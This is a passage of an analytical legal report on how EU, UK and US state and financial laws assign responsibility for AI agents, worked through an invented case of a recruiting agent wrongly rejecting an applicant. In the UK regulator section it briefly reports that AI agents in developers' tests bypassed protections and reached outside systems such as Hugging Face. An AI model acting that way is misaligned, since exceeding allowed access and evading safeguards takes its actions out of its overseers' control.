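The best argument for joint control comes from a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Fashion ID, an online clothes shop. The shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The Court held that the shop could be a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. R's agent likewise sent B an applicant's data, and both companies gained from the exchange.

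However, Fashion ID had put the button on its own website, whereas R had never heard of B. R may be answerable for its agent's choice of B, but that does not mean R and B decided anything together. Joint controllers must also agree how to divide their duties, and two companies that do not know of each other cannot have done so. R and B are more likely to be separate controllers, though a regulator could reasonably apply the Fashion ID judgment to the query itself, which would let the applicant exercise data protection rights against either company over the exchange. If they are separate controllers, the applicant has to take up the rejection with R and the record with B, and may not know that B exists.

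B could also have duties over the rejection without being a joint controller. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision itself when it calculates a person's score and a lender draws strongly on that score. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the lender usually cannot explain a score it did not calculate. The comparison is imperfect because B's label was not a score and expressed doubt. But R's agent rejected the applicant because of B's record, and only B could explain how it had matched the name.

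### The UK regulators in autumn 2026

In its January report, the ICO states that organizations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents that they "develop, deploy or integrate". Its reason, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), is that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". On 8 October the ICO repeated the point to the largest developers. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor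 compliance".

The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells business readers that they are responsible for how an agent handles personal data and that, for the most part, the company that built it is not. This fairly summarises a typical deployer's position, but the ICO's enquiries went largely to companies that build agents. A developer is using the agent itself when the agent escapes its safeguards during the developer's own test. If the same weakness appears in a customer's business, the customer may be the controller, but the developer is still the one that can repair the model.

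On 30 October the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, which coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). They set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual people. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) added what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. According to Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), the regulators complained in the letter that firms had not consistently approached them early or openly.

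Loosemore summarises the October statement as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, "not least to those offering them to consumers". The emphasis on sellers makes sense for consumer agents. The AI Act does not count a private user, such as someone booking a holiday, as a deployer, so the company offering the agent is the obvious party to regulate. R is a business using an agent for its own hiring, so the ICO's position on organizations that deploy agents applies to it more directly.

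### Whether the deployer should carry the main duty

Reed and colleagues argue that, from a regulator's point of view, the organization carrying on the regulated activity has to be primarily responsible because it governs the setting in which the AI acts on its behalf. They do not claim that it can control everything the AI does. R decided to use an agent for hiring, knows what the jobs require and saves its recruiters' time. It could also have had a recruiter review the agent's decision before the applicant was rejected.

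Employers already answer to regulators for staff whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, which would treat agents similarly. A competent recruiter would have asked what "possible match" meant before rejecting anyone. R would therefore have fallen short of this standard, and the regulator could establish that without inspecting M's model.

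The same paper also contains much of the case against relying on the deployer. An agent is less predictable than an employee, may have a different tolerance for risk from the organization using it, and cannot reliably explain what it did. The deployer often can't learn about the risks from its suppliers. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or be unaware of a risk, and some risks appear only when several companies' systems interact, as happened with R and B. A contract helps only if the deployer knows what to ask for. Reed and colleagues conclude that rules aimed only at the deployer make it answerable for risks it can neither understand nor control.

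Such rules can also discourage deployers from looking for problems, because a deployer that monitors its agent closely collects evidence of its own failures, while one that barely looks can plead ignorance. Article 26 limits this effect by making monitoring a duty, but R only has to suspend the agent when it has reason to suspect a risk, and careful monitoring would give it that reason.

The objection excuses R from some duties but not others. R could not have inspected M's model or learned how B uses its labels, so it could not fulfill a duty to guarantee the accuracy of every record the agent finds. But R did not need to understand the model to have a recruiter read rejections based on criminal records.

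Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer as the main regulated party and add duties for suppliers, based on how much each supplier contributes to the risk, what it knows about the risk and what it can prevent. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded their research, but the proposal would increase the duties of companies like Microsoft. Reed and colleagues also suggest that regulators publish guidance on what deployers should ask their suppliers. The guidance would not oblige V or M to answer, but it would make it harder for them to refuse when R negotiates a contract. It would not help with B, because R and B never negotiated a contract.

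## Developers and deployers in US state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so the states have been defining the regulated parties themselves. Several use the terms "developer" and "deployer" but define them differently, and none copies the EU's definitions. Below, R's warehouse and the rejected applicant are always in the state whose law applies.

### Colorado's definitions of 2024

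In 2024, the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 24-205*, the first comprehensive state AI law. It defined a developer as anyone doing business in Colorado who develops or "intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system, and a deployer as anyone doing business there who uses a high-risk system. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one about jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

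Intended purpose mattered less here than in the EU, because whether a system was high-risk depended mainly on what it did "when deployed". A general assistant became high-risk once an employer used it to rank applicants, whatever its maker had advertised. However, the maker's duty of care covered only the uses it had intended and contracted for.

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by the system. V would have had to give R documentation on the agent's training data, limits and testing. R would have needed a risk management policy, a yearly impact assessment and a public statement about its systems. R would also have had to notify applicants and give those it rejected the reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal.

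A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need the policy, the assessment or the public statement. To qualify, it had to stay below 50 for as long as it used the system, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, not train the system on its own data, and pass on to consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still owed applicants reasonable care, notice, reasons and an appeal.

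### Colorado's replacement of 2026

Colorado's legislature postponed its 2024 law from February to June 2026 and then replaced it. The governor signed the new act on 14 May after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. That seems to leave the 2024 law in effect for the second half of 2026, but only the attorney general can enforce it, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it over the summer.

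The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which processes personal data and produces output that helps someone decide about an individual. The technology is "covered" if it materially influences a consequential decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. V's agent qualifies because it rejects people on its own.

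A deployer is still a business that uses such a system. A developer is now a business that does any of the following:

- develops covered ADMT or makes it commercially available
- develops a component that is meant, marketed or contracted for use in covered ADMT
- deliberately changes the use of other ADMT so that it becomes covered.

V is a developer because it sells the agent for use in hiring. M is a developer only if it markets its model, or contracts to provide it, for decisions of this kind. The act also exempts the maker of a component that ends up in a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge, which gives M a reason not to ask what V is building.

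Even if M counts as a developer, the act may require little of it. A developer must provide documentation to each deployer of covered ADMT "developed by the developer", and M developed only a component. The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 partly address this problem. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), they would require a "midstream developer", which builds another company's covered ADMT into its own product, to obtain the first developer's documentation and pass it on. But a bare general-purpose model may not count as covered ADMT for this purpose.

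R's position is simpler than in the EU. If R wrote the agent in-house for its own use, it would be a deployer, not a developer, whereas the AI Act would make it a provider. R also cannot become a developer by adjusting the settings of V's agent, because only a change that turns an uncovered system into a covered one would make it a developer, and V's agent is already covered.

The duties are also lighter. V must describe the agent's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and explain how to monitor it and review its decisions. If V replaces the underlying model and the change is likely to affect the results, V must notify R but needs no new assessment. R must tell applicants that it uses the agent. Within 30 days of a rejection, R must explain the agent's role and how applicants can request the data, correct errors and ask for human review.

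That review could have corrected the mistake in the test case. The reviewer has to consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. A reviewer who opened B's record would have seen the words "possible match". But the review happens only after the rejection, if the applicant asks, and "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The 2026 act has no exemption for small deployers, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out. This has a limited effect on small employers, because the old exemption mostly released them from duties that no longer exist for anyone, and they already owed notices, corrections and appeals. The main new duty for a ten-person firm using V's agent is to keep records for three years.

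### Where B fits, and whether the applicant would hear of it

B is probably a developer too, if it offers its agent for checking job applicants. It could argue that it runs a database, which the act excludes, but its agent does more than store records, because it matches names and then labels the results. B has a better argument that its agent was a component that V's agent used without B's knowledge, since B may have known nothing about the system that sent the query.

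It is unclear whether B is also a deployer. According to the law firm Ogletree, the attorney general has asked the public whether a staffing agency that runs the technology or an employer that relies on the output has the deployer's duties. The answer would probably affect B and R as well, since B ran its agent and R relied on the result. The act fits R better because R made the decision and is the company the applicant knows.

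The applicant also needs to find out that B exists. The act requires R to explain how to request the sources of the data, but only to the extent that the developer gave R that information. V did not know about B either. A revised draft of the rules, dated 6 October, would go much further. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes a rule that would require deployers to identify their sources by name and would presume that a deployer knows the source of any information a vendor uses on its behalf.

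Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and asks for categories of sources instead, or at least for a duty limited to the deployer's direct source. The objection is reasonable for data that has passed through several brokers but weak for B, because R's agent sent the query and paid for the answer from R's account, so R could find B's name in its own records. A category such as "background-check company" would not tell the applicant whom to ask for a correction. The Chamber's fallback would probably still reveal B, but not any court or broker that supplied the record to B.

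Weiser must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw expects them only shortly before then, and reports that the attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Applicants cannot sue under the act itself, so its effect depends on enforcement by that office. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the office in the first year.

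In lawsuits under existing discrimination law, the act requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and makes a developer liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. A contract term that makes one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct is generally void, so V could not use its standard terms to pass liability for its own discrimination to R. These rules don't help an applicant whose only complaint is a false record. The applicant would first need a discrimination claim, for example that loose name matching produces more false records for some ethnic groups.

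### Texas: the same words with few duties

Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, is the narrower successor of HB 1709, which might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement. HB 149 defines developers and deployers more broadly than Colorado does. A developer is anyone who develops an AI system that someone offers or provides in Texas, and a deployer is anyone who deploys one for use there. Neither definition depends on the kind of decision, the size of the company or the risk. Under these definitions, M and V are developers, R is a deployer, and B is both.

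The law can define these parties so broadly because it imposes few obligations on private companies. It mainly prohibits them from developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting self-harm or discriminating unlawfully against a protected group. The attorney general has to prove intent, and a disparate effect on a group is not enough to prove it. A developer is also not liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way.

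All four companies in the test case are regulated parties, but none has broken the law because none intended to reject an innocent applicant. Texas avoids most of the overreach of HB 1709 by requiring intent, but its law doesn't cover harm that results from carelessness. The number of companies a definition includes is therefore a poor measure of how much a law regulates.

### California: businesses that its privacy law already covers

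California's rules on automated decisions have no developer or deployer. The state's privacy agency wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act, so they bind a "business" as that act defines it. This is a for-profit company that does business in California, decides why and how to process personal information, and meets one of three tests:

1. It has yearly revenue above about $26.6 million.
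2. It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households.
3. It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The first part of the definition resembles the GDPR's definition of a controller, and the rest excludes most small firms. R is such a business if it is a fairly large retailer. V is normally R's service provider, which handles applicants' data under contract and must help R comply. If V is large enough to be a business itself and trained its technology on personal information, it must also give R the facts R needs for a risk assessment.

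The duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. R will have to notify applicants before using the agent, explain its use on request, and let them opt out unless an exception applies. One exception covers companies that let applicants appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. The rules do not cover a decision if a qualified employee analyses the output, considers other relevant information and can change the result. If such an employee reviewed every rejection, R would therefore be free of the Californian duties on automated decisions. In Colorado, R would probably still be a deployer. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumes material influence whenever the reviewer has seen an output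 about the applicant and reaches a result consistent with it, although evidence of an independent review can rebut the presumption.

Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation and discourages human review. The criticism has some force, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. California's approach has the opposite weakness. Employers have a strong incentive to describe a reviewer's hurried click as human involvement, so the regulator has to examine how reviewers actually work.

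California's rules probably don't cover B's handling of the records themselves, because the state's privacy act largely exempts information that consumer reporting agencies handle under federal credit reporting law. That federal law also governs many employment checks. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), Colorado's act applies to various data sets that California's rules exempt, and the Colorado rules are likely to influence AI policy more widely for that reason.

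### Laws that pick out the largest developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, defines developers by training compute and revenue, regardless of whether their models are used for hiring or any other particular purpose. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the company's later fine-tuning of the model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

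With the invented figures used earlier for the EU's thresholds, M is not a frontier developer at all. Its 1.8 × 10²⁵ training operations exceed the EU's threshold but are less than a fifth of California's. Suppose M's next model has a trillion parameters and M trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

M now exceeds the threshold. When it releases the model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from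 its internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer.

V, R and B have no duties under SB 53. R may well have revenue of several billion dollars, but it has not trained a frontier model, and V's fine-tuning used far too little computation to count as training one. M has duties, but they don't cover the hiring error because it isn't a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. M could comply fully and still supply a model that treats a possible match as a conviction.

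New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, regulates nearly the same party as SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. M would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days allowed under SB 53, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

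The change from a test of computing spending to a test of revenue matters for a company that trains cheaply. Spending reflects how much effort went into a model, but the same sum buys a more powerful model every year as the price of computation falls. A company's revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply. A start-up with a very powerful model and few customers would therefore avoid the heaviest duties in both states.

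### The operator of a companion chatbot

California's SB 243 regulates only "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The AI Act uses the word far more broadly. A companion chatbot is a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations.

If a company builds a companion app on M's model, the company is the operator and M is not, unless M also offers a companion chatbot. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might mistake it for a person. It must maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and add protections for users it knows to be minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. It can do this without retraining the model. Unlike Colorado's act, the law lets an injured user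 sue, for at least $1,000 per violation.

A companion chatbot's single operator is easy to identify because the chatbot has one obvious point of contact with the user. The recruiting agent has no equivalent, since the applicant deals with R's careers page, R deals with V's product, and V's product found B. SB 243 also excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service and business operations, so neither V nor R would be an operator even if the agent chatted with applicants.

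### AB 316 and the defence that the AI did it

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It creates no regulated party and imposes no duty in advance. The rule resembles the Dutch and British regulators' position on data protection, but applies to lawsuits. Colorado's 2026 act similarly provides that using automated technology in a consequential decision is no defence to any obligation under state or federal law.

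If the applicant sued R for negligence, R could not argue in its defense that its agent had decided on its own to treat B's record as a conviction. The rule would also stop V from blaming the agent, or M from blaming the model. It removes the worst outcome, in which every company blames the software and nobody pays the applicant.

AB 316 does not determine whether R, V or B should pay. The applicant still needs a legal claim and has to prove it. The statute expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. R could argue that V designed the agent badly, V could blame B's label, and B could reply that the label claimed only a "possible match".

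R may also recast the argument about autonomy as one about foreseeability, by saying it could not have foreseen that the agent would find an unknown company and misread its answer. The statute allows evidence about what R could know, but this evidence rests on the same facts as the barred defence, and a court would have to separate the two. It could sensibly ask whether R could have foreseen this kind of mistake, rather than the exact chain of events. An employer that lets software reject people without review can foresee that the software will sometimes rely on bad data.

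### Federal pre-emption

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and since late 2025 the Trump administration has been trying to restrict state regulation of AI. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the president signed an executive order in December 2025 that established an AI Litigation Task Force, and the administration proposed a legislative framework in March 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the order singled out only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act.

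The AI company xAI sued to block that act on 9 April. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, xAI argued that the act compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague and violated equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case, objecting that the act required AI companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected groups such as races and sexes. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the department's move as the administration's first court challenge to a state's power to regulate AI. All sides asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might change the law. The legislature did so within weeks, and the 2026 act does not include the duty the department objected to.

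Other states also retreated. Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that state lawmakers had given up some broader plans, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, but were passing more targeted laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has made that argument against every federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026).

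Congress could override the state laws, and two drafts show that the wording would decide which companies benefit. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ban would most clearly displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so M would answer to the federal government instead of California and New York. R's duties in Colorado would probably survive because they concern the use of a system. The effect on V is less clear because it develops a system on top of someone else's model.

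A Senate draft from September goes further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Depending on its final wording, it could also remove R's state duties, and the federal duty of care might not replace them. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the state laws still stand.

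The table assumes that M has trained the larger model and earns more than $500 million a year.

| Law | M (model) | V (recruiting agent) | R (employer) | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Developer only if it markets or contracts its model for such decisions and knows of the use | Developer | Deployer | Probably a developer; deployer status open |
| Texas HB 149, in force | Developer; must avoid prohibited purposes | Developer; same | Deployer; same | Both; same |
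| California's automated decision rules, from January 2027 | No duty for this decision | Usually R's service provider | Regulated business, if it meets a size or data test | Largely exempt for its records |
| California SB 53, in force | Large frontier developer | None | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | None | None | None |
| California SB 243, in force | None, unless it offers a companion chatbot | None | None | None |
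| California AB 316, in force | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy if sued | Same | Same | Same |

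## The licensed firm in financial regulation

Financial regulators identify most of their regulated parties before those parties do any business. A company that wants to take deposits, deal in shares for clients or provide payment services must first get a regulator's authorization. From then on, the regulator holds the company responsible for the activity, whatever staff, software or suppliers it uses. In the test case, K is licensed because it is a bank. Hiring warehouse staff or training a language model doesn't require a financial licence, so financial regulators have no general authority over the other companies.

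### Authorization as a scoping design

The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime to carry on a regulated activity by way of business without authorization or an exemption, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Customers can usually get out of agreements made that way and recover their money. The Treasury decides which activities need authorization, and lawyers call the boundary around them the regulatory perimeter.

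The perimeter depends on what a company does, not on what kind of company it is or what technology it uses. In *The Mills Review*, a report on AI in consumer finance for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) notes that the FCA can regulate an activity whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" carries it out.

A company can become a provider under the AI Act without noticing, for instance by changing a setting. This is unlikely to happen with a bank, because a firm needs authorization before it can operate as one. The regulator first checks that the firm has an office in the country, enough money and suitable managers. Licensing also addresses the problem in Shavell's model that a party with few assets takes too little care. Capital requirements raise what the firm stands to lose, and the regulator can withdraw the licence even if no customer sues.

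A licence gives the regulator power over one company in the agent chain, and only for listed activities. If the harm arises elsewhere in the chain, or from something that is not a financial activity, the licensed firm may have no relevant duty.

### Responsibility for outsourced work

Under the FCA's rules, a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. In April 2018, for example, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company, Sabis, had built and ran with the help of many subcontractors. The platform failed, disrupting service at every branch and for a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers. In 2022 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB £48.65 million but did not fine Sabis.

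US regulators take the same approach. In 2023, the three federal banking agencies told banks in joint guidance that using a third party does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and lawfully. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 over weaknesses in how it had moved its systems to the cloud. A hacker had copied data on about 100 million Americans from the bank's storage at Amazon Web Services, but the OCC did not penalize Amazon.

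If K screened payments with an agent built on M's model and the agent wrongly froze customers' accounts, K could not defend itself by pointing out that M had changed the model. K would have to show that it had chosen M carefully, tested the agent and kept a way to switch it off. A large bank can demand more information from a supplier than R could from V, but it has much less bargaining power with the few companies that sell the leading models. Reed and colleagues' objection to relying on the deployer also applies here. The regulator always has someone to fine, but that firm may not have been able to prevent the failure.

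### The named senior manager

British regulators also hold individuals responsible. The Senior Managers Regime, introduced for banks in 2016 after the financial crisis, requires a firm to put a manager approved by the regulator in charge of each main part of its business. A formal statement sets out each manager's responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

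TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the bank's outsourcing. The PRA fined him £81,620 in 2023, finding that TSB had not obtained enough assurance from Sabis that it was ready to run the platform. Abarca had to make sure that somebody tested the supplier's claims, though he did not have to inspect the code himself.

Mills gives a reason for punishing individuals that applies particularly to AI. Firms racing to adopt it might treat fines as a cost of growth, but a manager has less reason to treat personal sanctions that way.

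The review describes five stages of delegation, named after the human's role:

1. The operator uses AI as a tool. (This has nothing to do with the "operator" in the AI Act or in California's SB 243.)
2. The collaborator plans and works together with the AI.
3. The consultant stage has the AI recommend and the human decide.
4. The approver authorizes actions that the AI has prepared.
5. The observer monitors an AI that acts by itself within set limits.

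Mills expects the Senior Managers Regime to work well in the first three stages. In the last two, AI systems become harder to understand and their behaviour may drift as models change. The review warns that, without further guidance, the regulator may be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party", or the responsible manager may lack meaningful control.

The words "de facto" matter because the formal statement will still name a manager. The review's chart rates accountability at the observer stage as clear but harder to exercise. Suppose K's head of payments approves an agent that freezes suspicious transfers, tests it properly and sets sensible limits. Months later M updates the model, and the agent starts freezing wages from one payroll company. The head of payments has probably taken reasonable steps, and no one decided to freeze the wages. The regulator can still act against K if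 K broke a rule, but it has lost the personal deterrent the regime was meant to provide.

"Reasonable steps" also presupposes that a manager can foresee what might go wrong. Reed and colleagues point out that people's legal responsibility for the agents they appoint or the machines they use is not absolute but depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions they took. A manager could therefore argue that an agent's failure was unforeseeable, as R might in a lawsuit under California's AB 316. A regulator could answer that the reasonable step was to limit what the agent could do.

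None of the firms that responded to the review wanted a different accountability model, but many wanted to know what counts as reasonable steps. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA in January to publish practical guidance on this by the end of the year. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, found that the examples did little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms using agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. The reminder does not specify how much checking is enough.

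In its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, the UK government aims to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability strong.

### What US banks must do about models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how US banks should manage the risk of faulty models. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank should understand a model's design and limits, normally validate it before first use, monitor its results and have independent experts challenge it. This also applies to models a bank buys, even though the vendor may withhold the code or training data.

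A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If K were an American bank, the guidance would cover a statistical model that scores payments for fraud, but not an agent that reads the score, writes to the customer and decides whether to release the payment.

The exclusion has limited effect. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains, banks must still manage these tools under the risk management expectations that apply to everything they do. The agencies also plan to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents. The guidance itself is not strictly binding. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

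Licensing has an advantage over designs that depend on defining the technology. If an AI law's definition left out agents, the law would have no regulated party for them. When US banking agencies leave agents out of their guidance, the bank is still the regulated party, though it lacks specific instructions about them.

### The broker that opens the market

Financial regulation also has a rule for a firm that lets somebody else's software act through it. US stock exchanges accept orders only from their members, which are mostly brokers. Some brokers used to let high-speed traders send orders to exchanges under the brokers' identities, bypassing the brokers' own checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010.

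A broker that gives a customer access to a market must have automatic controls that check orders before they reach it. The controls must block orders that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, that appear to be duplicates, or that would break trading rules. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. It must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

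The rule sets the same limits whether an order comes from a human trader, a simple algorithm or an AI agent, and the broker does not need to understand how any of them reached its decision. The same controls apply to the broker's own trading.

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. The SEC's order of October 2013 describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012. A technician installing new code on the eight servers that routed Knight's orders had missed one, and nobody had checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had not deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop once it had filled the order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares. As a result, when the switch activated Power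 Peg on the missed server, it kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

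Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to a control that could stop orders. The positions reached more than 3,000 times that limit. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost on the trades.

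The rule had been in force for a year by then and did not prevent the failure, but it gave the SEC a clear case. The SEC could ask whether Knight had working controls at the point where orders left its system, without deciding whether the technician, the programmers of 2005 or the managers were most to blame. A similar rule could suit any company through which agents place orders or make payments. Such a rule works best when errors show up in the size, price or number of transactions. A broker can tell that 4 million trades are too many without knowing why the software made them, but K could not have told from a single small payment that a criminal record belonged to someone else.

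### Reaching suppliers without a licence

Because many banks use the same few technology companies, regulators who check each bank separately can miss a risk that the banks share. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, US banking agencies can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. The EU and the UK have more recently given regulators direct powers over the most important suppliers.

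The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms first. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, include certain rights in those contracts, such as access for inspections, and plan how to leave a supplier. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities then designate some suppliers as critical, considering how much damage a failure would do and how easily firms could replace the supplier. One of the authorities becomes the lead overseer for each critical supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a supplier obstructs this oversight, the lead overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators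 can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service.

The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. They included IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, Accenture and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The UK's equivalent is the regime for critical third parties. HM Treasury (2024) expects to designate only a small number of suppliers, usually on the regulators' recommendation. Its first four designations, made under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The four are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, each through a British or European subsidiary. FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee had urged the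 Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers.

Whether any of these is an AI company depends on the definition. Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, and all the cloud companies sell access to models. But no company whose main business is developing models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the first EU list or among the first four British designations. If K reached M's model through Google Cloud, the regulators would oversee the cloud service but not M. Mills notes that the British regime does not depend on the technology, so the Treasury could designate M if M's failure would threaten the financial system.

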